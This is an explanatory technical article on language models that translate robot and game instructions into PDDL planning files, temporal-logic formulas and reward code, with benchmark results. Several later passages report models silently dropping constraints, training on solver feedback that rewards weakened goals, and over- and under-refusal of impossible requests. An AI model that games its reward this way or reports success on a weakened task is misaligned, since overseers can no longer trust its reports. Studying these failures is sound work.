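# Language models as translators of instructions into formal goals, planning domains and reward code

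## From an instruction to a formal objective

Engineers can put a large language model between a person and a machine in two ways. The model can choose the machine's actions itself, or it can work only as a translator: it rewrites the person's instruction in a formal language, and a separate program works out the actions from that text. Translation of this kind runs in a fixed order:

```
instruction → translator → formal objective → solver → behaviour
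```

The language model translates the instruction into a formal objective, which may be a goal for a planning program, a formula of temporal logic, or a reward function (code that scores a robot's behaviour step by step). A second program, the solver, then pursues this objective without receiving the original instruction. The solver may be a planner, a synthesiser that builds a controller from a formula, or a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

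A home robot might be told to "take the bottle to the pantry and never enter the bedroom". This instruction combines an errand with a prohibition, and only the errand is easy to express in all three formal languages.

### Why add a translator

Researchers first used language models to translate instructions into formal goals because the models were bad at planning, which existing planners could do well. Most classical planners are sound, meaning that any plan they return is correct, and complete, meaning that they find a plan if one exists. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, gave these two properties as their main reason for leaving the search to a planner. Translating instructions into logic has similar benefits. Cohen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding*, point to tools that check whether a model of a system satisfies a formula, tools that build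 controllers guaranteed to satisfy it, and counterexamples that explain a failure. A formula is also a short text, which a person can at least try to read before a robot acts on it.

Part of this case is now out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 new tasks from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and GPT-3.5 solved none. The best classical planner, with half an hour per task on a single processor core, solved 234. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the tasks with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

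Language models are not guaranteed to find a plan when one exists, or to find the shortest one, and they use orders of magnitude more energy than a classical planner. Their plans can also be invalid, so Corrêa and colleagues ran each one through VAL, a program that checks plans, and threw out those that failed. VAL could check the plans only because the tasks were already in a formal language. If the models had received an English sentence and returned a plan, VAL would have had no goal to check it against. So even if a language model plans very well, the instruction must still be translated into a formal goal if somebody wants the plan verified.

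Whether translating instructions into a formal language also raises the success rate now depends on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that such a pipeline took GPT-5.4 to a perfect score on three of four task sets from the benchmark PlanBench, far above its results when planning unaided. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 97% either way. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) found that direct planning did better overall. The study added one-sentence rules, much like the bedroom rule, to standard puzzles, and success often fell by half for both approaches. On block-stacking problems with an added rule, Gemini-3-Flash scored 74% when it first wrote the planning files and then edited them to include the rule, compared with 59% when it planned directly. On a room-navigation game, the two methods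 tied at 57%. The pipeline is therefore useful today mainly for verification and legibility, and only sometimes improves the success rate as well.

### The errand as a planning goal

A classical planning task consists of states, actions and a goal. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024), a benchmark for translators, defines these using sets. A state *s* is the set of facts true at a given moment. An action *a* has preconditions, which must hold before it is performed, a set of facts it adds, add(*a*), and a set it deletes, del(*a*). Performing *a* in *s* produces the state (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). The goal *g* is also a set of facts, and any state that contains all of *g* satisfies it. A plan is a sequence of actions leading from the initial state to such a state.

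PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard way to write this down, and it splits the description into two files. The domain file states which actions exist, when they are possible and what they change. The problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. Suppose the kitchen opens onto the bedroom and the hallway, the bedroom leads straight to the pantry, and the hallway leads there by way of the laundry room. The problem file might then contain:

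```
(:objects kitchen bedroom hallway laundry pantry - room
          bottle - item)
(:init (robot-at kitchen) (at bottle kitchen) (hand-empty)
       (connected kitchen bedroom) (connected bedroom pantry)
       (connected kitchen hallway) (connected hallway laundry)
       (connected laundry pantry))
(:goal (at bottle pantry))
```

The shortest plan has four actions: pick up the bottle, move to the bedroom, move to the pantry, and put the bottle down. This plan is correct for this file, but it does what the person ruled out.

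Adding `(not (robot-at bedroom))` to the goal does not enforce the rule against entering the bedroom. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) explains that versions of PDDL before PDDL3 evaluate top-level goals only in the final state. The four-action plan ends with the robot in the pantry, so it still passes. The addition may even do harm, because a person skimming the file could see "not" beside "bedroom" and easily conclude that the file contains the rule.

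The prohibition can enter PDDL by other doors. For the rule "Do not stack block1 on top of block2", Huang and colleagues added a new predicate to the domain file and a new precondition to the stacking action, then listed the forbidden pair in the problem file. The bedroom rule would need the same treatment, with `(not (forbidden ?to))` among the preconditions of moving. A translator that writes only problem files, on top of a domain file that an expert has fixed, cannot do this. (It could delete the bedroom's doors from the map, which keeps the robot out by misdescribing the house.)

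PDDL3, the extension that Gerevini and Long describe, has a separate field for conditions on the whole sequence of states, where the rule takes one line: `(always (not (robot-at bedroom)))`. *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) shows how an ordinary planner can respect such a rule. A compiler works out the condition under which each action would break the rule, and adds the opposite of that condition to the action's preconditions. The compiler therefore makes much the same edit to the moving action automatically. However, in the tests by Huang and colleagues, language models did consistently worse with PDDL3 than with plain PDDL, largely because more of their files failed to compile.

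### The same instruction in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, was made for statements about what happens along the way. It takes simple true-or-false propositions, joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for time. X means "at the next moment", F "at some moment from now on" (eventually), G "at every moment from now on" (always), and *p* U *q* means that *p* holds until *q* becomes true, which must happen. The household instruction becomes:

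F(bottle_in_pantry) ∧ G(¬in_bedroom)

The prohibition takes only a few symbols to write. In the examples Huang and colleagues use to teach their translator, a ban on entering the backyard becomes `G(!backyard)`, and a rule to visit the bathroom before the bedroom becomes `(!bedroom) U bathroom`. To find behaviour that fits a formula, a solver can first turn the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that steps through a behaviour state by state and accepts or rejects it. The solver can then search for a behaviour that the automaton accepts.

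The propositions in a formula must be connected to the world. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes a labelling function that maps each state of the system to the propositions true in it. Grounding links the word "bedroom" to the proposition `in_bedroom`, and that proposition to a region of the actual floor. The grounding can be wrong even when the formula is correct.

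The formula above has two flaws. F only requires the bottle to be in the pantry at some moment, so a robot that delivers it and then carries it back to the kitchen has complied. The PDDL goal would not have allowed that, because it is checked at the end. Writing F(G(bottle_in_pantry)), "eventually, and from then on always", fixes this. The second flaw is that G covers the present moment too, so if the robot starts in the bedroom, the formula is false from the outset and no behaviour can satisfy it. The compiler by Bonassi and colleagues treats PDDL3's `always` in the same way and reports such a problem as unsolvable. But "never enter" surely lets the robot walk out. A closer translation is G(¬in_bedroom → X ¬in_bedroom), which requires that whenever the robot is outside the bedroom, it is still outside a moment later.

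### The same instruction as reward code

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. An agent acts, usually in a simulator, and a reward function scores each step. The algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, so as to raise the expected total score. It commonly discounts later scores, multiplying a reward at step *t* by γ^*t* for some γ below 1. In Eureka, a system from 2023, a language model writes the reward function. For the bottle it might write:

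```
def reward(state):
    r = 0.0
    if state.bottle_in_pantry:        r += 1.0
    if state.robot_room == "bedroom": r -= c
    return r
```

The bedroom rule has become a penalty, *c*, and whether the best policy obeys the rule depends on the penalty's size. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the episode ends on delivery. The route through the bedroom delivers at step 4 and is in the bedroom at step 2, so it scores 0.9⁴ − 0.9²*c*, or about 0.66 − 0.81*c*. The route through the laundry room delivers at step 5 and scores about 0.59. The best policy therefore goes through the bedroom when *c* = 0.05 and through the laundry room when *c* = 0.5. In a larger house where the way round takes 20 steps, the same code with *c* = 0.5 favours the bedroom again, because the short cut still scores 0.25 and the way round scores only 0.12.

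Raising *c* to 10 fixes that problem but creates another. Suppose the hallway floor is slippery and, on one trip in ten, the robot slides into the bedroom at step 3 before going on to the pantry. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 10 × 0.9³, about 0.73, which outweighs the 0.59 for delivery. The best policy is then to stay in the kitchen forever, which never fulfils the instruction, even though setting out would fulfil it nine times in ten.

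This is an instance of a general result in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The paper considers translations that set the rewards without knowing how likely each movement is to succeed, and requires every reward-maximising policy to be optimal for the original specification. With discounted rewards, no such translation exists in general for reaching a place or for staying out of one, even with reward machines, which are reward functions with a finite memory of what has happened. The obstacle is discounting. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) replaces it with long-run average reward and constructs reward machines whose best policies also have the highest possible probability of satisfying an LTL formula. In the slippery house, that probability is still only 90%. Reward code can strongly discourage entering the bedroom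 but cannot forbid it.

### What the solver proves

A planner or synthesiser guarantees only that a behaviour satisfies the objective φ in the world model *M*. This guarantee establishes that a household robot did as it was told only if φ matches the person's instruction and *M* matches the house.

Either premise can fail while the other holds. If the map is perfect but the goal is only `(at bottle pantry)`, which doesn't mention the bedroom, the planner correctly certifies a walk through the bedroom. The synthesiser can also be given a perfect formula and a map in which `in_bedroom` covers only the area around the bed, and it then correctly certifies a walk across the bedroom rug. In practice the premises are less separate, because the translator often writes part of the world model too. A PDDL problem file contains both the starting state and the goal, and omitting one fact can make the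 starting state wrong even when the goal is right. Reinforcement learning gives an even weaker guarantee, since training may not find the policy that maximises the reward, even in the simulator.

A wrong objective can still produce good behaviour. If the kitchen had no door to the bedroom, the goal without the bedroom rule would have produced a plan that obeyed the rule anyway. Huang and colleagues raise this worry about their own benchmark, which scores whether the plan passes, not whether the generated files describe the task. They found no accidental successes in 20 samples checked by hand and called the rate negligible. That sample is small for such a conclusion, since finding none in 20 is compatible with a true rate above one in ten.

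### Too weak and too strong

A formal objective is too weak if it permits behaviour that the instruction rules out, and too strong if it forbids behaviour that the instruction allows. The goal `(at bottle pantry)` is too weak. G(¬in_bedroom) is too strong for a robot that starts in the bedroom. An objective can also be both. If a translator swaps the rooms and writes G(¬in_bathroom), the objective permits entering the bedroom and forbids entering the bathroom. Reward functions rank behaviours instead of permitting or forbidding them, so we judge a reward function by what its best policy does. The household reward is too weak at *c* = 0.05. On the slippery floor, it is too strong at *c* = 10.

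An objective that is too strong is often easier to notice than one that is too weak, because the planner finds no plan or the robot stays in the kitchen and somebody complains. Some cases are harder to spot, such as a needless ban on the hallway that only makes the walk longer. An objective that is too weak still yields a valid plan, and the error does damage only if the solver uses the extra freedom. An optimising solver will use it whenever the forbidden route scores better, and people tend to state a prohibition where the convenient route would break it.

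### Levels of correctness

"The model produced correct PDDL" can mean at least four things. Each example in the table passes the tests in the rows above it but fails the test in its own row.

| Level | What it requires | A household file that fails here |
|---|---|---|
| Parseable | The text is well formed | A bracket is missing |
| Solvable | Some plan reaches the goal | The starting state lists no door into the pantry |
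| Semantically correct | The file describes the same task as a trusted reference | The reference contains the bedroom rule and the file does not |
| Faithful | The file matches what the person meant by the instruction | The reference itself leaves out the bedroom rule, and the file agrees with it |

A problem file can be parseable and solvable but still describe the wrong task. On *Planetarium* in 2024, 96.1% of the problem files that GPT-4o wrote were parseable and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were semantically correct. Zuo and colleagues count two files as the same task if some one-to-one renaming of the objects makes their starting states and full sets of goal states match, so differences in object names alone don't count as errors. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, accept a file only if it passes a parser,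 a check against the domain file, a planner, a plan validator and a language model acting as critic. They then compare it separately with a reference. The two results differ substantially, and additional runs with the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern, with acceptance often high and agreement with the reference more variable.

A translation can differ from the reference without being wrong, because the reference is one person's encoding of the task. A translator that writes F(G(bottle_in_pantry)) where the reference has F(bottle_in_pantry) fails the comparison, though its formula is arguably closer to the request. In an actual kitchen, nobody has written a reference in advance, so semantic correctness can't be tested, and somebody has to judge faithfulness directly from the sentence and the file.

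The levels are also not strictly ordered. If the bottle is in the bedroom, a faithful translation of the instruction has no solution, and the right answer to give the person is that no plan exists. Huang and colleagues deliberately allow such cases in their benchmark. A pipeline that sends the file back for revision until the planner succeeds would treat that answer as an error, which the translator could most easily remove by dropping the bedroom rule.

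## Translating a task into a planning problem

In the simplest version of the pipeline, the translator writes only the problem file. LLM+P, the 2023 system by Liu and colleagues, works this way, and it needs two things from people beforehand. An expert writes one domain file for everything the robot can do, and somebody supplies a worked example, which is a short task in English with its correct problem file. A new task then goes through four steps:

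1. The prompt gives GPT-4 the worked example and an English description of the new task.
2. GPT-4 writes the problem file for the new task.
3. A classical planner, Fast Downward, reads this file together with the expert's domain file and searches for a plan.
4. GPT-4 puts the plan back into English, or a robot carries it out.

Liu and colleagues tried this on a home robot. They asked it to take a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and throw away an empty soup can from the side table. GPT-4 copied the distances between the places into the problem file and added a line asking for the lowest total cost. The planner had the robot carry the bottle to the side table, put it down, throw away the can, then pick the bottle up again and take it to the pantry, at a total cost of 22. GPT-4's own plan, which had a total cost of 31, was to deliver the bottle first and then go back for the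 can.

### A faulty file for five blocks

The second step is where most failures arise. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in which a robot arm restacks blocks on a table. Five blocks stand in one tower: b5 on b3, b3 on b4, b4 on b2, b2 on b1, and b1 on the table. The goal is to have b1 on b2, b3 on b5 and b4 on b1. Without a worked example, GPT-4 wrote the goal correctly, but its starting state had two errors. Rearranged from the top of the tower down, it was:

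```
(:init (on b5 b3)  (on b3 b4)  (on b4 b2)  (on b2 b1)
       (clear b5)
       (empty)            ; the domain file calls this (arm-empty)
                          ; missing: (on-table b1)
)
```

The first error is an invented predicate. Liu and colleagues' printed prompt contains the description and a request for a problem file, but no domain file, so GPT-4 had to name the predicate for an empty arm without access to the expert's name for it. A planner normally rejects a file with a predicate that the domain doesn't declare, so this error would show up immediately.

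PDDL treats any fact absent from the starting state as false, so the missing fact means that b1 rests neither on the table nor on another block, and the arm can't pick it up. The goal requires moving b1, so no plan exists even with the predicate's name corrected. If the person had only wanted b3 on b5, the planner would have found a correct four-action plan without touching b1, and nobody would have noticed that the file was wrong.

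The worked example fixed both errors. It contained `(arm-empty)` and an `(on-table ...)` fact, and GPT-4 followed the pattern. The planner then returned a twelve-action plan.

Liu and colleagues then tested both methods on seven domains from past planning competitions, with 20 tasks in each. The table gives the share of tasks for which GPT-4 wrote a correct plan by itself (with an example plan in its prompt) and the share that LLM+P solved.

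| Domain | GPT-4 planning alone | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 30% | 90% |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 0% | 0% |
| Grippers (carrying objects between rooms) | 50% | 100% |
| Storage (moving crates) | 25% | 85% |
| Termes (building towers) | 0% | 20% |
| Tyreworld (changing tyres) | 15% | 90% |

In these figures, any valid plan counts as a success, even if it isn't the best one. When the planner had to find the best plan within 200 seconds, LLM+P fell to 20% on Barman and 10% on Tyreworld because of the time limit, not the translation. It scored 0% on Floortile because GPT-4's translation left out facts about which tiles are next to which, so the planner was given a disconnected floor and found no way across it.

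Without the worked example, LLM+P scored 0% in all seven domains. Much of this failure probably came from vocabulary rather than from a poor grasp of planning by GPT-4. A model that hasn't been given the domain's names will almost always get at least one wrong, and one wrong name is enough to make the translation fail. Later studies usually put the domain file in the prompt.

The results in the left-hand column are more out of date than those in the right. In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025), whose current version covers models from 2026, GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every Blocksworld task without a planner. But when tasks in Logistics, a parcel-delivery domain, were given in PDDL, Claude Opus 4.8 solved half of them and GPT 6 Sol solved 2%.

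### Reasoning that stays with the translator

The translator has to do some reasoning before the planner can start searching. Suppose the instruction is to move a key chain to the box with three books. A simple PDDL goal names particular objects, as in `(inReceptacle KeyChain1 Box2)`, so the translator has to count the books in each box to decide which box to name. If it miscounts, the goal will still be well-formed, and the planner, which never receives the words "with three books", will send the key chain to the wrong box.

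Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models*, gave variants of GPT-3.5 a planning domain, a starting state and usually one worked example, and asked only for the goal. When the instruction described every stack block by block, 99% of the Blocksworld goals were correct. For household tasks, 100% of the goals were correct when the instruction was fully specified, as in "Put a sliced apple on the plate". The result was the same for "Set the table for two persons", where the model had to supply the cups, plates and cutlery.

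Instructions that needed counting or spatial reasoning did much worse:

- For the box with two books the model was right 96% of the time, and for the box with three books 74%.
- When the instruction identified a sofa by a book that lay in a box on that sofa, accuracy was 59%. With the book two boxes deep, it was 53%.
- A stack with a given number of blocks came out right 57% of the time.
- Sorting all the blocks into stacks of a single colour succeeded 19% of the time.

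Xie and colleagues also found failures that didn't involve arithmetic. When they described stacks as plain lists, some "from bottom to top" and some "from top to bottom", accuracy fell to 52% because the model got the order wrong when the list began at the top. The model also copied the worked example too closely. If the example had two stacks, it tended to write two even when the instruction asked for four. For goals with twelve blocks, accuracy was 32% when the example had four blocks and 99% when it had twelve.

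To find out where the model's reasoning failed, Xie and colleagues asked it direct questions about the starting state. On yes-or-no questions about Blocksworld, such as whether one block was on another, it was right roughly 40 to 60% of the time, about the same as guessing. It could still write correct goals in that domain, apparently by following the form of the example. In the household domain, by contrast, the model often correctly identified which box held more books but then wrote a goal that put the object in the other box.

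One case is hard to score. Given "Put Book5 next to Book4. Do not move Book4", the model was right 99% of the time. Without the second sentence, it wrote goals that moved both books to a new place. Those goals match the words of the instruction, since the books end up side by side, but most people would be surprised to find that Book4 was no longer on the shelf.

These figures are for GPT-3.5 and are weak evidence of how well a current model counts. But the planner still cannot check whatever the translator resolves before writing the file.

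### When two files describe the same task

A planner cannot check the translation, so Zuo and colleagues compare each generated file in their Planetarium benchmark with a reference file. Comparing the text would not work, because two files can describe the same task but differ in the order of the facts, the names of the objects and the amount of detail in the goal.

Under the definition given earlier, the full sets of goal states must match once the objects are renamed. Listing all those states would take far too long, so the algorithm works on the facts instead. A two-block example shows how:

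```
reference   (:init (arm-empty) (on-table a) (clear a) (on-table b) (clear b))
            (:goal (on a b))

generated   (:init (clear x) (clear y) (on-table x) (on-table y) (arm-empty))
            (:goal (and (on x y) (on-table y) (clear x) (arm-empty)))
```

First, the algorithm turns each file into two scene graphs, one for the starting state and one for the goal. Every object and every fact becomes a node, and edges run from each fact to the objects in it. The edges have labels for the predicate, the object's position in the fact, and whether the fact belongs to the start or the goal. The position label distinguishes `(on a b)` from `(on b a)`.

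Second, the algorithm completes the goals. A PDDL goal leaves open whatever it doesn't mention, but some unmentioned facts must still be true. If a is on b and there are no other blocks, then b must be on the table, nothing can be on a, and the arm must be empty. The algorithm adds these facts to the reference goal, and the generated goal already contains them.

Third, the algorithm looks for an isomorphism, a matching of nodes under which the two graphs have the same edges and labels. Here, matching a with x and b with y works, so the files count as equivalent.

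Now put a third block on the table in both files, c in the reference and z in the generated one, and leave the goals alone. The reference goal `(on a b)` now allows b to stand on c, c to lie on top of a, or the arm to be holding c. None of the three extra facts is bound to be true any longer, so the algorithm adds nothing, and the files no longer match. The generated goal has become too strong, although its wording is the same as before. (Every plan for it still puts the right block on the right block, so a person who had asked for just that would have no complaint.)

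Some instructions don't say which objects to use. For example, "Make a tower of height 3" allows any three blocks. For such instructions, the algorithm compares the starting states and the goals separately, so that the objects in the goal act as placeholders.

The completion step also limits the method, because someone has to write rules for each domain about which facts follow from which. Zuo and colleagues did this for Blocksworld, Gripper (where a robot carries balls between rooms) and a simplified Floor Tile. They prove that the algorithm returns "equivalent" exactly when the definition holds in those domains, but no such test exists for an arbitrary domain file.

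Only 24.8% of GPT-4o's problem files passed this test in 2024, although nearly all of them were solvable. Some files described the task correctly but failed because they declared types for their objects, such as `- block`. Many PDDL domains do this, but the Blocksworld and Gripper files in Planetarium do not. The models added types apparently because the versions in their training data had them, and scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored types. Even after training on the benchmark's own examples, the best retrained model, Gemma 2 27B, reached only 34.2%.

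### The same test in 2026

In September 2026, Rosa and colleagues reported results on a sample of 60 Planetarium tasks per run, using the same equivalence test. Each model received the domain file and, in half of the runs, one worked example. The table shows how many files were semantically correct after up to two rounds of automatic repair, with the number correct on the first attempt in brackets.

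| Model | Without a worked example | With one worked example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27% (18%) | 42% (40%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% (93%) | 98% (97%) |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% (97%) | 100% (98%) |

Two or three years ago, the method failed without the worked example. For the strongest models, the example and repair now each make a difference of a few percentage points at most.

The equivalence test accepts correct files that a stricter comparison would reject. Rosa and colleagues also ran such a comparison, which allows renamed objects but doesn't complete the goals. Only 77% of the final files Opus 4.7 wrote without a worked example matched. The other 14 of its 60 files would have counted as wrong, although they described exactly the right task.

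Opus 4.7's 100% is based on 60 files, so its true error rate could still be almost 5%. The tasks were also small. Across the cases in the three domains that the equivalence test covers, including some from a second benchmark, the reference files average 13 starting facts and 5 goal facts. About four fifths of the tasks in the full Planetarium set have more than 40 facts, so GPT-4o's 24.8% and Opus 4.7's 100% are not directly comparable. The gap between GPT-4.1-mini and the two newer models is more reliable, because all three were tested on the same kind of sample.

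For domains with numbers and durations, Rosa and colleagues could use only the stricter comparison, and neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 matched the reference in more than a quarter of the cases. Many of those mismatches may be harmless, but it is difficult to know how many without an equivalence test for such domains.

### Descriptions that are already half PDDL

A larger doubt is whether the English in these datasets is natural enough. A typical explicit description in Planetarium reads "b1 is clear. b1 is on the table. b2 is clear", with one sentence for each fact in the file. Templates also produce the benchmark's abstract descriptions, such as an instruction to invert every stack. Rosa and colleagues concede that much of their data is formal and close in structure to the PDDL it should become. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a newer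 benchmark with 13 domains, but its descriptions also come from fixed templates, with no free paraphrase.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* that this one-to-one correspondence may make translators look better than they are. Given line-by-line descriptions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote perfect Blocksworld files for up to 100 blocks. But people describe large tasks more compactly. One of the paper's examples is a single sentence about 10,000 blocks, with all the even-numbered ones in one stack, which takes tens of thousands of lines to write in PDDL. On compressed descriptions like this, even the best models lost more than half their accuracy in some domains, and occasionally all of it.

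Jiang and colleagues remedied this problem by having the model write a short Python program that prints the problem file, using a loop to express the phrase "all the even-numbered ones". With this change, the best models stayed at 100% as the tasks grew.

Ordinary language also leaves out facts that a feedback loop won't restore. Huang and Zhang (2024), in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, wrote the same tasks in up to three styles, from near-PDDL to natural English, and had models produce the whole description, including the domain file. Accuracy fell as the English became more natural. A person explaining how to pick up a block doesn't mention that the hand is then no longer empty, but the planner requires that fact. Those models are now old, and newer ones may well fill such gaps better. The near-perfect scores of 2026 don't show whether they do, because the task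 descriptions used in those tests leave few gaps.

### Goals that nobody could write

People also ask for things that a given domain file cannot express. Most benchmarks exclude such requests, because every description in them was derived from a PDDL file. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) uses such requests for half of its test.

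Their application is video-game testing at the company Filuta AI. An expert writes the domain file for a game once, software reads the starting state from the game itself, and testers type what they want to try, so the translator writes only the goal. Employees contributed 90 goals in their own words, more than half of them from people who had never modelled anything in PDDL or seen the domain files. The goals cover four competition domains and four game-like ones. A correct PDDL goal exists for 45 of them, and for the rest the right response is to explain that the goal cannot be expressed.

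In the shooter game, "Eliminate bot b1" can be translated into a goal, but "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun" cannot, presumably because no fact in the domain records which weapon eliminated a bot. The instructions "jump ten times" and "hide under a staircase" fail for similar reasons. Which instructions count as translatable is partly a matter of convention. In the strategy game, Balyo and colleagues count "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" as translatable, although a goal cannot express "as fast as possible", but they count "harvest 10000 resources within 20 minutes of gameplay" as impossible to translate.

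The prompt contained the domain file, the list of objects and the tester's sentence. It also listed four reasons why a goal might be impossible to express: planning formalisms of this kind cannot state it, the domain lacks the right predicates, the objects don't exist, or the wording is too ambiguous. The six models date from 2025.

| Model | Correct | Goal written though none was possible | Goal refused though one was possible |
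|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 4 | 2 |
| o3 | 93% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3 | 3 |

The differences between the models are too small to rank them, since one goal changes a model's score by about one percentage point. The percentages correspond to 33 wrong answers out of 540. In 18 of those 33, a model wrote a goal for a request that had none. Only one of the 540 answers had invalid syntax.

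Invalid syntax does little harm because the parser rejects the file and somebody notices the error. When a request is inexpressible, the translator can still write a valid goal that leaves out part of it, and no error is reported. Suppose a translator receives the shotgun request and writes only that the bot must be dead. The planner finds a way to kill the bot with a pistol, a plan validator confirms that the plan achieves the goal, and the tester reads that the shotgun test has passed. A translator that may write only the goal can lose the bedroom rule in the same way, because it has nowhere to put the rule and writes just `(at bottle pantry)`.

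When part of an instruction can't be expressed in the planning domain, a language model may drop that part or invent what is missing. Xie and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a goal that put two oranges on the table in a kitchen with no oranges, and the model made up two orange objects. An invented object or predicate has a fair chance of causing a parser error or leaving the planner without a plan. Dropping part of the instruction is more dangerous because it makes the planning problem easier, so the planner will never expose the omission.

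Training can push a translator towards such omissions. If developers reward a model whenever the planner solves its file, a weakened goal gets at least as much reward as a faithful one. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, identify this as the central difficulty in learning from a planner's feedback. To limit the effect, they trained a model with extra roles for judging and editing. The model solved 70.8% of its PlanBench tasks, but only 66.3% faithfully.

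The six models wrote a goal for 4 to 9% of the inexpressible requests. If one instruction in ten were inexpressible, the models would wrongly write a goal for between one in 225 and one in 110 of all instructions. The share of inexpressible instructions and the error rate will both vary by application, and the error rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 45 inexpressible requests. Balyo and colleagues also didn't check the models' explanations, so a refusal for the wrong reason counted as correct.

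The rate depends heavily on the prompt. With an earlier version that lacked the list of reasons, the models wrote many more impossible goals. Prompts probably have a similar effect in other settings. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models pictures of real scenes with 6,069 instructions that a robot should decline or query, such as a request for a rubber duck when there is none. These models plan the actions themselves instead of writing goals. Without special prompting, the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or queried only 39.0% of the instructions, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, only 16.5%. Better prompts raised the robot model's score to 93.6%. However, a model that refused everything would have scored 100%, because the set contains no instructions that should be carried out. Balyo and colleagues avoided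 this problem by splitting their tasks evenly between possible and impossible ones. Their models refused few of the possible tasks, which suggests that a warning in the prompt need not cause many needless refusals.

Many of the impossible goals are impossible only because of how the domain file is written. If the shooting action in the shooter game's domain recorded which weapon killed which bot, the shotgun request would be an ordinary goal. In this set-up only the expert can add that record, and the tester who needs it may never have seen the file.

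## Writing the planning domain itself

If the translator writes the domain file as well as the problem file, people can ask for things that no expert foresaw, such as the shotgun test in the shooter game. But the domain file defines what every action requires and changes, and the planner has no other source for this information. A mistake in the file can therefore produce a plan that goes wrong in the real world, even if the goal is correct.

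### A tray with a glass on it

Suppose the instruction is "take the tray to the hallway", and a glass is standing on the tray in the kitchen. The goal `(at tray hallway)` is correct. A sound domain file might describe lifting like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters   (?x - item ?r - room)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?r) (at ?x ?r) (hand-empty)
                     (clear ?x))       ; nothing stands on ?x
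  :effect       (and (holding ?x)
                     (not (at ?x ?r)) (not (hand-empty))))
```

The starting state contains `(on glass tray)` but not `(clear tray)`, so the robot can't lift the tray yet. If the file also has an action for taking one item off another, the shortest plan has five actions: take the glass off the tray, put it down, pick up the tray, move to the hallway, and put the tray down.

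If the translator leaves out `(clear ?x)`, the planner returns a plan with three actions: pick up the tray, move, and put it down. The plan checker VAL accepts the plan because it uses the same faulty file, in which nothing happens to the glass. In the real kitchen, a robot with suitable sensors might not carry out the first action. If it does, the glass will probably fall to the floor.

In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to describe how a household robot picks things up from furniture. Its description left out the possibility that other objects are stacked on the object to be picked up, even though the list of available predicates included ones for stacking.

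Only some kinds of mistake show up in the planner's output. Leaving out one of an action's preconditions, or a fact that the action should delete, never rules out a correct plan, as long as no precondition or goal requires a fact to be false. The planner still finds plans, so its output gives no sign of the mistake.

| Mistake in the domain file | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | Lifting doesn't require `(clear ?x)` | All correct plans remain, and wrong ones join them |
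| Missing deletion | Lifting doesn't delete `(hand-empty)`, so the robot can pick up a second item with a full hand | All correct plans remain, and wrong ones join them |
| Superfluous precondition | Lifting requires `(light-on ?r)`, and no action turns on a light | Some or all correct plans disappear |
| Missing addition | Lifting doesn't add `(holding ?x)` | Some or all correct plans disappear |

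A missing precondition can also let a plan violate a prohibition. The check `(not (forbidden ?to))`, which keeps the robot out of the bedroom, has to be in every action that moves the robot. If the translator includes it in `move` but omits it from `push-cart`, a robot told to take the cart to the pantry may push it through the bedroom. PDDL3's `always`, which applies to every action, would prevent this, but only if the effects of `push-cart` include the robot's new room.

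### Writing one action at a time

Guan and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write each action separately. The prompt contained two example actions from Blocksworld, a description of the robot and its surroundings, a short description of the action, and a list of the predicates GPT-4 had defined so far. After the last action, they repeated the process with the full list, because a predicate defined late may matter to an earlier action. For instance, GPT-4 might not define a predicate for whether a cupboard is shut until it writes the action for opening one.

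A validator then checked for syntax errors, and graduate students who knew PDDL marked all the others. In 41 actions across three domains, GPT-4 made 59 errors, only three of them in syntax, while GPT-3.5 made over 350. Some of GPT-4's errors were harmless, such as a redundant precondition. Of its 59 errors, 53 were in the 22 actions of a new household domain and six were in the 19 actions of Logistics and Tyreworld, which come from planning competitions. The household domain was more complicated, and GPT-4 had probably seen versions of the competition files in training.

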